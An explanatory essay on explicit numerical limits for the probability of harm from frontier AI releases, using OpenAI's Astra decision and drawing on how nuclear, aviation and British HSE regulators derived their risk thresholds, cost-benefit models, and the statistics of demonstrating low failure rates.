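# Explicit limits on the probability of harm from AI systems, and how they are relaxed under commercial pressure

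## What is an explicit limit on the probability of harm?

An explicit limit on the probability of harm is a number, set in advance, for how likely a given harm may be before someone must refuse or restrict an activity. Aviation and nuclear regulators use such limits. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same kind of decision before each release, but they mostly make it without such limits.

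OpenAI had to make such a decision in the late summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company wrote that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level on its scale, in an unreleased model called Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. By September 1, the company had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach that level and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

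OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no figure, such as one in a hundred or one in a million, for how unlikely such harm must be before the risk counts as sufficiently minimized. An outsider who thought a decision wrong would therefore have no numerical limit to cite.

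### Risk, and a limit on it

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take this definition from international safety standards. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do so for attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

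E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. With 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $5 million lost each time, the expected harm is $100 million a year. The AI's contribution is the difference between this figure with AI and the same figure without it.

A risk threshold can limit the probability of a harm of a given size. This keeps probability and severity separate, whereas multiplying them loses information. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of ten deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but few people would regulate them the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The broader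 term is a risk acceptance criterion, which covers any rule for when the remaining risk is acceptable, whether numerical or verbal, such as "sufficiently minimize".

How strict a limit is depends on the size of the harm as much as on the percentage. As Anterola and colleagues summarize them, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws of this kind, uses a similar threshold, far below the thousands of casualties in its other framework. A 1% limit on the chance of catastrophe would be much stricter under the legal definition, because many more events would count.

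### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Two kinds of proxy can take the place of explicit limits on risk. One is a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and an earlier US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says regulators like imperfect proxies such as compute because they are easy to administer and predictable for companies. But these proxies can go out of date. The same work gives the compute used to pre-train a language model as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests a likely reason, which is that advances in reasoning had begun to unlock new abilities without as much training as before.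 In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, and it would use compute only as a first filter.

A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, is a level of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. The threshold describes what a model can do, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way.

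A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Capability thresholds have become the most common of the three in AI. The evaluator METR found them in nine of twelve published safety policies, according to Anterola and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum calls them an "effective compromise", closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. That seems to explain why developers chose them. A company can test its own model, but the chance that a stranger will use the model to shut down a hospital next year also depends on the stranger, the hospital and much else that the company cannot test, and estimating that chance is a separate problem.

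Ziosi and colleagues object to this compromise because capabilities show mainly that a harm is possible and often leave out circumstances such as who the attackers are, which makes it hard to justify or calibrate the matching safeguards. Companies' thresholds are also inconsistent. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model can reach OpenAI's second-highest level, High, without triggering DeepMind's threshold.

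A capability threshold also doesn't settle whether to release a model. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an "enabling capability threshold", which identifies a model that could do extreme harm without further safeguards, followed by an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", which determines whether the model may go ahead with safeguards added. Astra crossed the capability threshold and still went ahead because OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough, which this scheme allows. A limit on the probability of harm would apply to that judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a developer with no stated risk tolerance still operates with an implicit one.

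Some frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

### What is the number per?

If a developer writes down a tolerance of 1%, the figure means nothing until the developer says whether it is per year, per deployment or per some other unit.

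Suppose a developer limits the probability of some defined disaster to 1% per release, and every release carries exactly that risk. If the releases are independent, the probability that ten in a row pass without disaster is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, which leaves about a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. By the 69th release, that chance exceeds one half. To keep the total risk over ten releases to 1%, the developer would have to limit each release to about 0.1%.

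The 9.6% figure assumes that the ten models fail independently. If a shared flaw made them all fail together or not at all, the chance of at least one failure would stay at 1%, and if no two could ever fail together, it would be 10%. Real models from one company share code, data and safeguards, so their chance is probably below 9.6%, but still above the 1% that a casual reader would take from the policy.

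A limit per year caps the total risk for the year however many models are released. Under a limit per release, the total grows with the number of releases, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models more often than ever. Limits per hour or per user also allow more total harm as use grows. At one in a billion per flight-hour, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year can expect a given type of fatal failure about once a decade. With ten million users, a one-in-a-million chance of injury per user per year means about ten injuries a year.

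The limit also needs a scope. The ten releases above could come from five companies that each released two models. Every company would have kept to its limit, but the public would face the same 9.6%. Risks also add up within a single model. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster through each of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3%. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers tend to accept or reject each risk separately and often leave the total implicit.

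A limit can also be ambiguous about what the risk is compared with. Absolute risk is the whole risk a system poses, whatever other systems exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, defends the marginal measure as generally sensible and easier to estimate. But the baseline has to be explicit. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Other developers use their own previous model or a rival's current one, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that they don't consistently say which they mean.

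If a limit applies only to the risk each model adds over the previous one, total risk can keep rising while every model complies. For example, if the limit is one percentage point and ten successive models each add half a point, all ten comply but the absolute risk rises by five points. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Commercial competition can also affect the choice of baseline, since some safety frameworks contain what may be called a competitor clause. GovAI describes these clauses as letting a developer lower its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

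The marginal risk from one developer can be far lower than the total risk from all of them. In the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant estimates that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from any one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another responds with an example in which three developers each independently have an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 99.2%, and without one of the three it would still be 96%. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of about three percentage points, roughly thirty times lower than the total.

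Finally, a limit may apply to inherent risk, which is the level before safeguards, or to residual risk, which is the level once they are in place. OpenAI decides on residual risk, considering the "scale and probability of harm", and asks that it stay within "acceptable levels", which the document does not quantify. The company does publish numbers about the safeguards themselves. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into helping with hacking, against 59% for its predecessor. This refusal rate is not a probability of harm, because it bears on only one part of the formula above, whether an attempt succeeds, and does not measure how many people will try or what they would destroy. The rate would also change with the form of release, since anyone who can download a model's weights can strip out its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues therefore scale expected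 harm up or down according to who gets access and how.

### Limit, target or consideration

Two organizations can adopt the same number and unit but be bound by them to very different degrees. A hard limit rules out any activity that exceeds it, whatever the benefits. Missing a target calls for more work but does not forbid the activity. The number may also be just one consideration that a decision-maker weighs against profits, scientific benefits or a rival's position.

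British nuclear regulation combines a limit on risk with a lower target. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. A plant in this range may run if the operator can show it has done what is practicable, but no benefit justifies running a plant above the upper figure.

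Some AI frameworks come closer to weighing risks against benefits. Under its framework, for example, Meta assesses both. If a 1% limit is only a consideration, a developer can release a model with a 2% probability of harm when the benefits look large enough. A developer can therefore loosen a limit without changing the number, by starting to treat a hard limit as a target, or a target as only a consideration.

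### Why state it in advance?

The main argument for setting a threshold in advance is that it guards against finding a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate, an advantage that Koessler and colleagues cite. By the time a risk estimate arrives, the developer has paid for the training run and customers are waiting. If the estimate is 3% and nobody has said how much would be too much, 3% can come to look tolerable. A developer that has already set a limit of 1% must withhold the model or raise the limit, and if the limit is public, outsiders can see the change. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers and regulators can prepare for a hazard before it materializes only if they know beforehand what would trigger action.

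The same paper raises the serious objection that a threshold rewards low estimates. The developer usually makes the estimate and also profits from the release. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones worked. The whole attack then succeeds about 3.1% of the time. If each step is put at 40% instead, the total drops to about 1.0%. An honest expert could defend either figure for any single step, so the total can shrink by two thirds without anyone lying. A safety margin, such as requiring the estimate to be at most half the limit, helps somewhat, but a motivated estimator can shade the numbers to meet that too.

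A developer can game capability thresholds too, by testing its model half-heartedly. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article of the same title by the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute, summarizes an expert meeting during the AI Action Summit where participants noted that governments and other outsiders can run their own capability tests. A probability based on expert judgment is harder to check by repeating the work. Participants also worried that a precise figure can conceal a value judgment. Some doubted that AI could follow the example of nuclear power and aviation, because AI is so new and there is so little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

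Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. If risk estimates become more reliable, they think risk thresholds should play a more direct role. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, because people have less reason to shade an estimate that does not decide the release by itself. But it also weakens the advance commitment, because the company can still decide at the time of release that a risk above the threshold is acceptable.

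## How do regulators and developers choose the number?

Regulators who set a limit usually start from a level of risk people already seem to accept, such as the everyday risk of accidents or an industry's past record, and calculate from there. Koessler and colleagues find three main approaches across industries: studying the risks people take in ordinary life, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries, which may explain why so many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. For nuclear power and aviation, the calculations behind the original limits survive.

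### Comparison with everyday risks

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces how it reached an answer in 1986. The commissioners adopted the principle that a plant should add no significant risk to its neighbours' lives, and set two limits. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

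Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) reproduces the arithmetic that followed. Accidents kill about five in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit on prompt death is

5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

or one in two million, for the average person living within a mile of the plant. Cancer kills about two in 1,000 a year, which gives a limit of one in 500,000 for people within ten miles.

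Nobody can observe risks that small. NRC staff therefore translated them into the frequency of events inside a plant, using a detailed study of the Surry plant in Virginia. They took a very bad early release of radioactivity, one too fast for people to evacuate, in which a person nearby would have about a 3% chance of dying promptly. Dividing the limit by that chance gives the highest tolerable frequency of such releases:

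5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The staff rounded this down to one in 100,000. For cancer, the worst release carried a 0.4% chance of death, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.004 = 5 × 10⁻⁴. The staff rounded that down to one in 10,000 per year and applied it to core damage (severe damage to the reactor's fuel), pessimistically assuming that the containment building always fails afterwards.

The core-damage figure is older than this derivation. In 1980, the NRC's own advisory committee proposed one in 10,000 as a goal for large-scale fuel melting. In 1981, an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed the same figure for serious core damage, but for a different reason. It argued that an accident like Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. So the later calculation looks more like a check on a number engineers already favoured than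 the source of it.

The choice of 0.1% was also a judgment. Many industry commenters preferred 1%. The commissioners conceded that a plant exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily pose a significant risk, but they thought the figure low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound about equal to the risks of routine living, one in 10,000 per person per year. That is 200 times the NRC's limit on prompt death.

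A limit of this kind also changes with its baseline. US accident deaths rose between 2016 and 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Nuclear Innovation Alliance calculates that counting overdoses would raise the NRC's limit on the risk of prompt death from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which would allow reactors to be more dangerous. The paper suggests that the NRC could avoid this increase because overdoses may not count as accidents to which people are "generally exposed", but deciding this requires another judgment.

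Regulators and developers also have to choose which harms to compare. The 1986 goals cover deaths but not contaminated land, although NRC staff later acknowledged that Chernobyl had shown how much contamination can matter. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring its risk. An AI limit with the same exclusion would not cover deliberate misuse, which is much of what frontier developers test for.

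### Working down from an accident record

Aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from the industry's accident record. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in its guidance on certifying large aeroplanes that serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes historically happened about once per million flight-hours, and that failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for serious accidents from all system failures combined is one in ten million per flight-hour.

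An engineer who designs the flight controls cannot check that total without analysing every other system too. The regulators therefore assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. If an aeroplane had 300 such conditions and each only just met its limit, the total would be three times the intended budget. The accident rate the method starts from is also out of date, because airliners have become much safer since. The same method would give a limit of one in ten billion if it started from a record of one serious accident per ten million hours.

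Still, the method has a clear advantage over comparison with everyday risks. The engineers started from past accidents in the activity they wanted to regulate, so their target was at least achievable. Besides limiting the probability, the certification rules forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Ziosi and colleagues give a similar rule, "no single failure shall cause loss of life", as an example of a safety goal.

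No such record exists for the worst harms from AI, although human drivers provide one for driverless vehicles. Nobody knows how many distinct ways a general-purpose model could cause a catastrophe, so even a guess like aviation's 100 would be hard to defend.

### A band between two limits

The British scheme of two limits with ALARP between them grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidance on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

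HSE first set the upper limit for workers, at a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations. For members of the public, on whom somebody else imposes the risk, it set a limit ten times lower. That limit, one in 10,000, was also close to the risk of dying on the roads. HSE set the lower limit at one in a million. It noted that a person's chance of dying in any year, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in 100. An extra one in a million increases that chance by only 0.01%, which HSE considered too small for most people to worry about.

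These figures are one person's chance of dying in a year. For a nuclear site, the regulator applies them to the risk that accidents there pose to someone outside the site. A person who lives near several hazardous sites could therefore face a higher total risk.

The legal test for what is "reasonably practicable" between the limits goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

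Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a one-in-20,000 chance of being killed by it in a year. A new safety system would cut that to one in 100,000 and last 20 years. It would prevent

1,000 × (0.00005 − 0.00001) × 20 = 0.8 deaths

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1.6 million. The operator could refuse to pay more than that under an ordinary cost-benefit test, but may have to under ALARP. HSE's guidance suggests multiplying the benefit by about two for low risks to the public and about ten for high ones, so the operator might have to spend between £3.2 million and £16 million. The law does not fix the multiplier, and a company and an inspector can easily disagree about it.

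This vagueness is the main complaint about ALARP and its American counterpart, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which applies to radiation doses. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abandon ALARA. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports the industry's view that compliance is costly, slow and uncertain. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money.

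The scientific case for requiring reductions below the dose limit rests on how radiation causes cancer. If every dose adds some risk, a dose just below the limit is not safe, and a cheap reduction is still worth making. The NRC accepts that premise. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency considered a pure "go/no-go" system but found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. Its proposal would keep the dose limits and replace ALARA with a "graded approach" to managing doses. The same argument seems to apply to AI. If the limit were the only requirement, a developer whose estimate fell just under it would have no reason to add even a very cheap safeguard.

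### Stricter limits for larger accidents

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between 1,000 separate deaths and one accident that kills 1,000 people. To make that distinction, regulators use frequency-fatality (F-N) curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator draws a line on the graph, and a plant whose curve rises above it is unacceptable.

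HSE's 2001 document fixes one point on such a line. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should not be more likely than one in 5,000 per year. A common way to extend the line is to hold F × N constant, which divides the frequency limit by ten when the number of deaths is multiplied by ten, so the limit for 500 or more deaths is one in 50,000 per year. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is steeper and divides the limit by 100 for the same increase in deaths. It allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and those with 100 or more once in ten million years.

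In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a milder "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. The coefficient is an exponent, so an accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000 deaths.

Giving extra weight to disasters may be justified because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, empty a region and destroy trust in an industry, so it may do more harm than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one, and a regulator who spends heavily to prevent one rare disaster may have less left to prevent common accidents that kill more people in total.

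The slope makes a large difference for harms on the scale that AI developers discuss. Extending both lines to an accident with a million deaths gives a limit of one in 100 million per year on the first line and one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year on the Dutch line. No analysis could show that a system meets the second limit. Regulators drew these lines for chemical plants, and extending them this far mostly shows that someone would have to choose the slope again for harms this large.

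### Weighing costs against benefits

Economists can derive a limit without looking at any other industry. Let B be the benefit if an activity goes well, L the loss if it ends in disaster, and p the probability of disaster. The activity is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)B exceeds pL, so the break-even probability is

p* = B ÷ (B + L)

If the benefit is $1 billion and the loss is $99 billion, p* is 1%. But both amounts are very hard to estimate when the benefit is a transformed economy and the loss is human extinction.

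In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones modeled when society should stop using an AI that raises growth but risks extinction. In the simplest version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. Society can stop at any time, keeping its gains and ending the risk.

Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. The trade is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). Jones estimates that a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption. Once it reaches ten, the trade is no longer worthwhile.

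How fast it rises depends on risk aversion (γ, or gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the last.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use before stopping | Consumption at that point, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
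| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

In the first row, γ = 1, so the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 6 + ln(c) when consumption grows by a factor of c. It reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4, or c ≈ 55, which takes 40 years of continuous growth at 10%. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁴, or 33%.

Raising γ from 1 to 2, both values that economists commonly use, therefore cuts the acceptable risk from a third to about 4%. At γ = 1, wellbeing can grow without limit, so a rich enough future can justify almost any gamble. At γ = 2 in this model, even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing by only a sixth above today's level. A single gamble for infinite wealth would then be worth taking only if the risk of extinction were below one in seven, about 14%. At γ = 3, that cut-off falls to about 8%. Nobody has lived at 55 times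 today's consumption, so we cannot observe which value of γ is right at that level.

The answer is just as sensitive to the annual risk. Under the model, AI should be started only if that risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. At γ = 1, AI should run for 40 years if the annual risk is 1%, for less than seven years if it is 1.5%, and not at all if it is 2%. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than these values do.

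Jones also finds that the acceptable risk is much higher if AI makes people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% chance of dying each year. Halving that chance makes the rest of their lives worth a third more, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even without economic growth.

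I doubt any developer could defend such a figure in public, but the calculation is not obviously mistaken. However, it counts only the wellbeing of people alive today. If it also counted the generations that extinction would prevent, the acceptable risk would be much lower.

A break-even figure also assumes that the only choice is to release the system now or never. Suppose B is 5 and L is 95, so that p* is 5%, and the current risk is 4%. Releasing now has an expected value of 1. If a year of safety work would halve the risk and the delay would reduce the benefit by 1%, waiting has an expected value of almost 3, so releasing now would be a mistake even though the risk is below the break-even figure.

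Nuclear regulators have mostly used cost-benefit analysis to decide which improvements are worth making. In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial value of $1,000 for each person-rem (a unit of radiation dose summed over a population) that a measure averts. The Atomic Industrial Forum had suggested $100, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the NRC's figure is $10 million per life. According to the NRC history, the agency's advisory committee worried in 1986 that such analysis might become "the major factor" in safety decisions. The final policy statement that year omitted the dollar figure.

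### Asking the people exposed

One way to choose the number is to find out how much risk people would accept. Before his proposal for nuclear power, Chauncey Starr had tried to infer this from behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones that offer similar benefits. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected that people's behaviour under existing conditions doesn't necessarily show what they find acceptable. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought many of these should be safer.

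Surveys about AI more often ask how worried people are, or whether development should slow down, than what probability of disaster they would accept. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. This suggests that many people would accept very little risk, but it doesn't give a number, because "proven safe" could mean a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to one respondent and no chance to another.

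Asking for a number directly creates other problems. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in 100,000 and one in ten million, and their answers are likely to depend on the options they see and how the question describes the benefits. The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Imagine five people whose limits are zero, one in a billion, one in a million, one in 1,000 and one in 100. The median is one in a million. The mean is about one in 450, more than 2,000 times higher, because the two highest limits make up almost all of the total.

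The objection from consent is that, whichever average is used, some people will face more risk than they agreed to. A skier chooses to ski, and an airline passenger can at least stay at home, but nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. If imposing a risk of death on someone requires that person's agreement, the limit in the example is zero, even if a majority votes for a higher one.

If the objection means that everyone put at risk must consent, it would also end aviation, because aeroplanes fly over the houses of people who never agreed to it. A more plausible version would require fair procedures and a fair share of the benefits instead of individual consent. That standard would still be hard to meet for AI, because many of the people at risk will see little of the profit and have no vote in the countries where the developers are based.

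### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on the risk of destroying the world comes from a magazine interview. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether its heat could set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, discussed the danger with Robert Oppenheimer that summer. In 1959, *The American Weekly* published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

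There are good reasons to doubt the story. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), describes the episode without the number. There, the bomb must never be made unless the physicists firmly conclude that it cannot ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who did much of the early work on the question, later denied that there had been any such probability. A 1946 technical report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller gives a safety margin rather than a probability, comparing how fast a fusion reaction in nitrogen would produce energy with how fast it would lose it.

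Even if Compton did say it, no one knows how he arrived at the number. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Perhaps that seemed small compared with the war. But an estimate that falls just under the limit is suspicious, particularly when the people who made it wanted to go ahead.

In May 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told *The Guardian* that AI companies should calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans would lose control of a superintelligent system, rather than just saying they feel good about it. He estimated this probability at 90% for a highly advanced AI.

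In Buck's account, Compton compared a calculated risk with a limit. The proposal includes the calculation but no limit. A company that published a Compton constant of 2% would have told the public something important, but it could still go ahead. Tegmark hoped that if several companies published the figure, it would create the political will for shared safety rules.

### Dividing a limit among developers

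Suppose a government settles on a limit for the whole industry, a one-in-10,000 chance per year that any AI system causes a defined catastrophe. Five developers each release four models a year. If every release gets an equal share, the limit for each is

(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (5 × 4) = 1 ÷ 200,000

Dividing the limit this way keeps the total risk within one in 10,000 even if the models share flaws, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. This assumes that each release's share covers all the risk the model will ever pose. If a limit of one in 200,000 applied per year and each model stayed in use for three years, about 60 models would be in use at once and the total annual risk could reach three in 10,000.

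Other industries have had to make the same kind of division. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit of one in 10,000, roughly their sum, to simplify licensing. A combined limit lets a company accept more of one risk if it has less of another. In 1985, the NRC's advisory committee supported a rule of thumb for reactors that no single issue should use up more than about 10% of a safety goal, which leaves room for unforeseen problems.

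Equal shares are easy to calculate, but they give a minor update the same allowance as a model with dangerous new abilities, and they let a developer gain allowance by splitting one release into two. If a sixth company enters with four releases, everyone's limit must fall to one in 240,000 or the industry will exceed its total. A regulator could auction the shares or reserve some for newcomers. No developer can set the right limit alone, because it depends on how many other companies there are and what they release.

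### Who has the standing to choose?

The methods give such different limits that the choice of method matters more than the arithmetic. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability of the event, so limits on individual risk apply directly. The NRC's standard for prompt death would allow a probability of one in two million per year, and the British upper limit would allow one in 10,000. Jones's model would permit a start at any probability up to about 1.7%, more than 30,000 times the NRC's limit.

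The choice of method therefore largely determines the limit, and a developer making that choice has an obvious conflict of interest. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a model and would lose at most $90 billion, its entire value, in a disaster. Its break-even probability is 10%. If the public would gain $50 billion and could lose $10 trillion, the public's break-even probability is about 0.5%. Even an honest company could choose a limit 20 times too high, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

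Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to define the limits, though they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. Developers understand the technology better, but that knowledge helps mainly with estimating the risk. It gives them no special authority on how much danger other people should bear. The NRC's advisory committee made the same distinction in 1980, when it treated setting safety criteria as a mostly social and political task and estimating risk as a technical one. The NRC then held two workshops that included industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment, and tried out a revised version for two years before adopting the final policy.

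Even regulators that have set their own numbers sometimes let applicants make part of the choice. When the NRC designed a new licensing route for advanced reactors, its staff wanted to write the 1986 health goals into the rule. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance reports that the commissioners refused, partly because they thought fixed goals would make the rule less flexible. Under the final version, which the NRC affirmed in March 2026, applicants propose their own risk metrics and objectives (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). The 2024 draft required those objectives to be acceptable to the NRC, whereas an AI developer can write its own limit into a voluntary policy without anyone else's acceptance.

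A national regulator's mandate is also too narrow for the problem. The NRC could reasonably consult only Americans about American reactors, but a catastrophe caused by a model trained in California could kill people in Lagos or Jakarta who had no say in the limit. An international agreement would have a better claim to represent them. Until there is one, the country or company willing to accept the most risk sets the limit for everyone.

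## How can anyone tell whether a system is below the limit?

To tell whether a system is below a limit, someone has to estimate its actual risk. The most direct way is to test the system many times and count the failures. When failures are too rare to count, researchers extrapolate from smaller samples. When the harm has never happened, they split it into the steps that would lead to it and estimate the probability of each. All of these methods work less well for rare failures, which are the ones the most important limits cover.

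### Counting failures

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that every trial is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

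p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so testers who see one failure need 4.7 million trials in total, with no others, to show the same limit at 95% confidence.

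A developer might be able to afford three million trials if each one is a short question. If each is a long task that costs $10 to run, the total is $30 million, and the developer has to pay it again for the next model.

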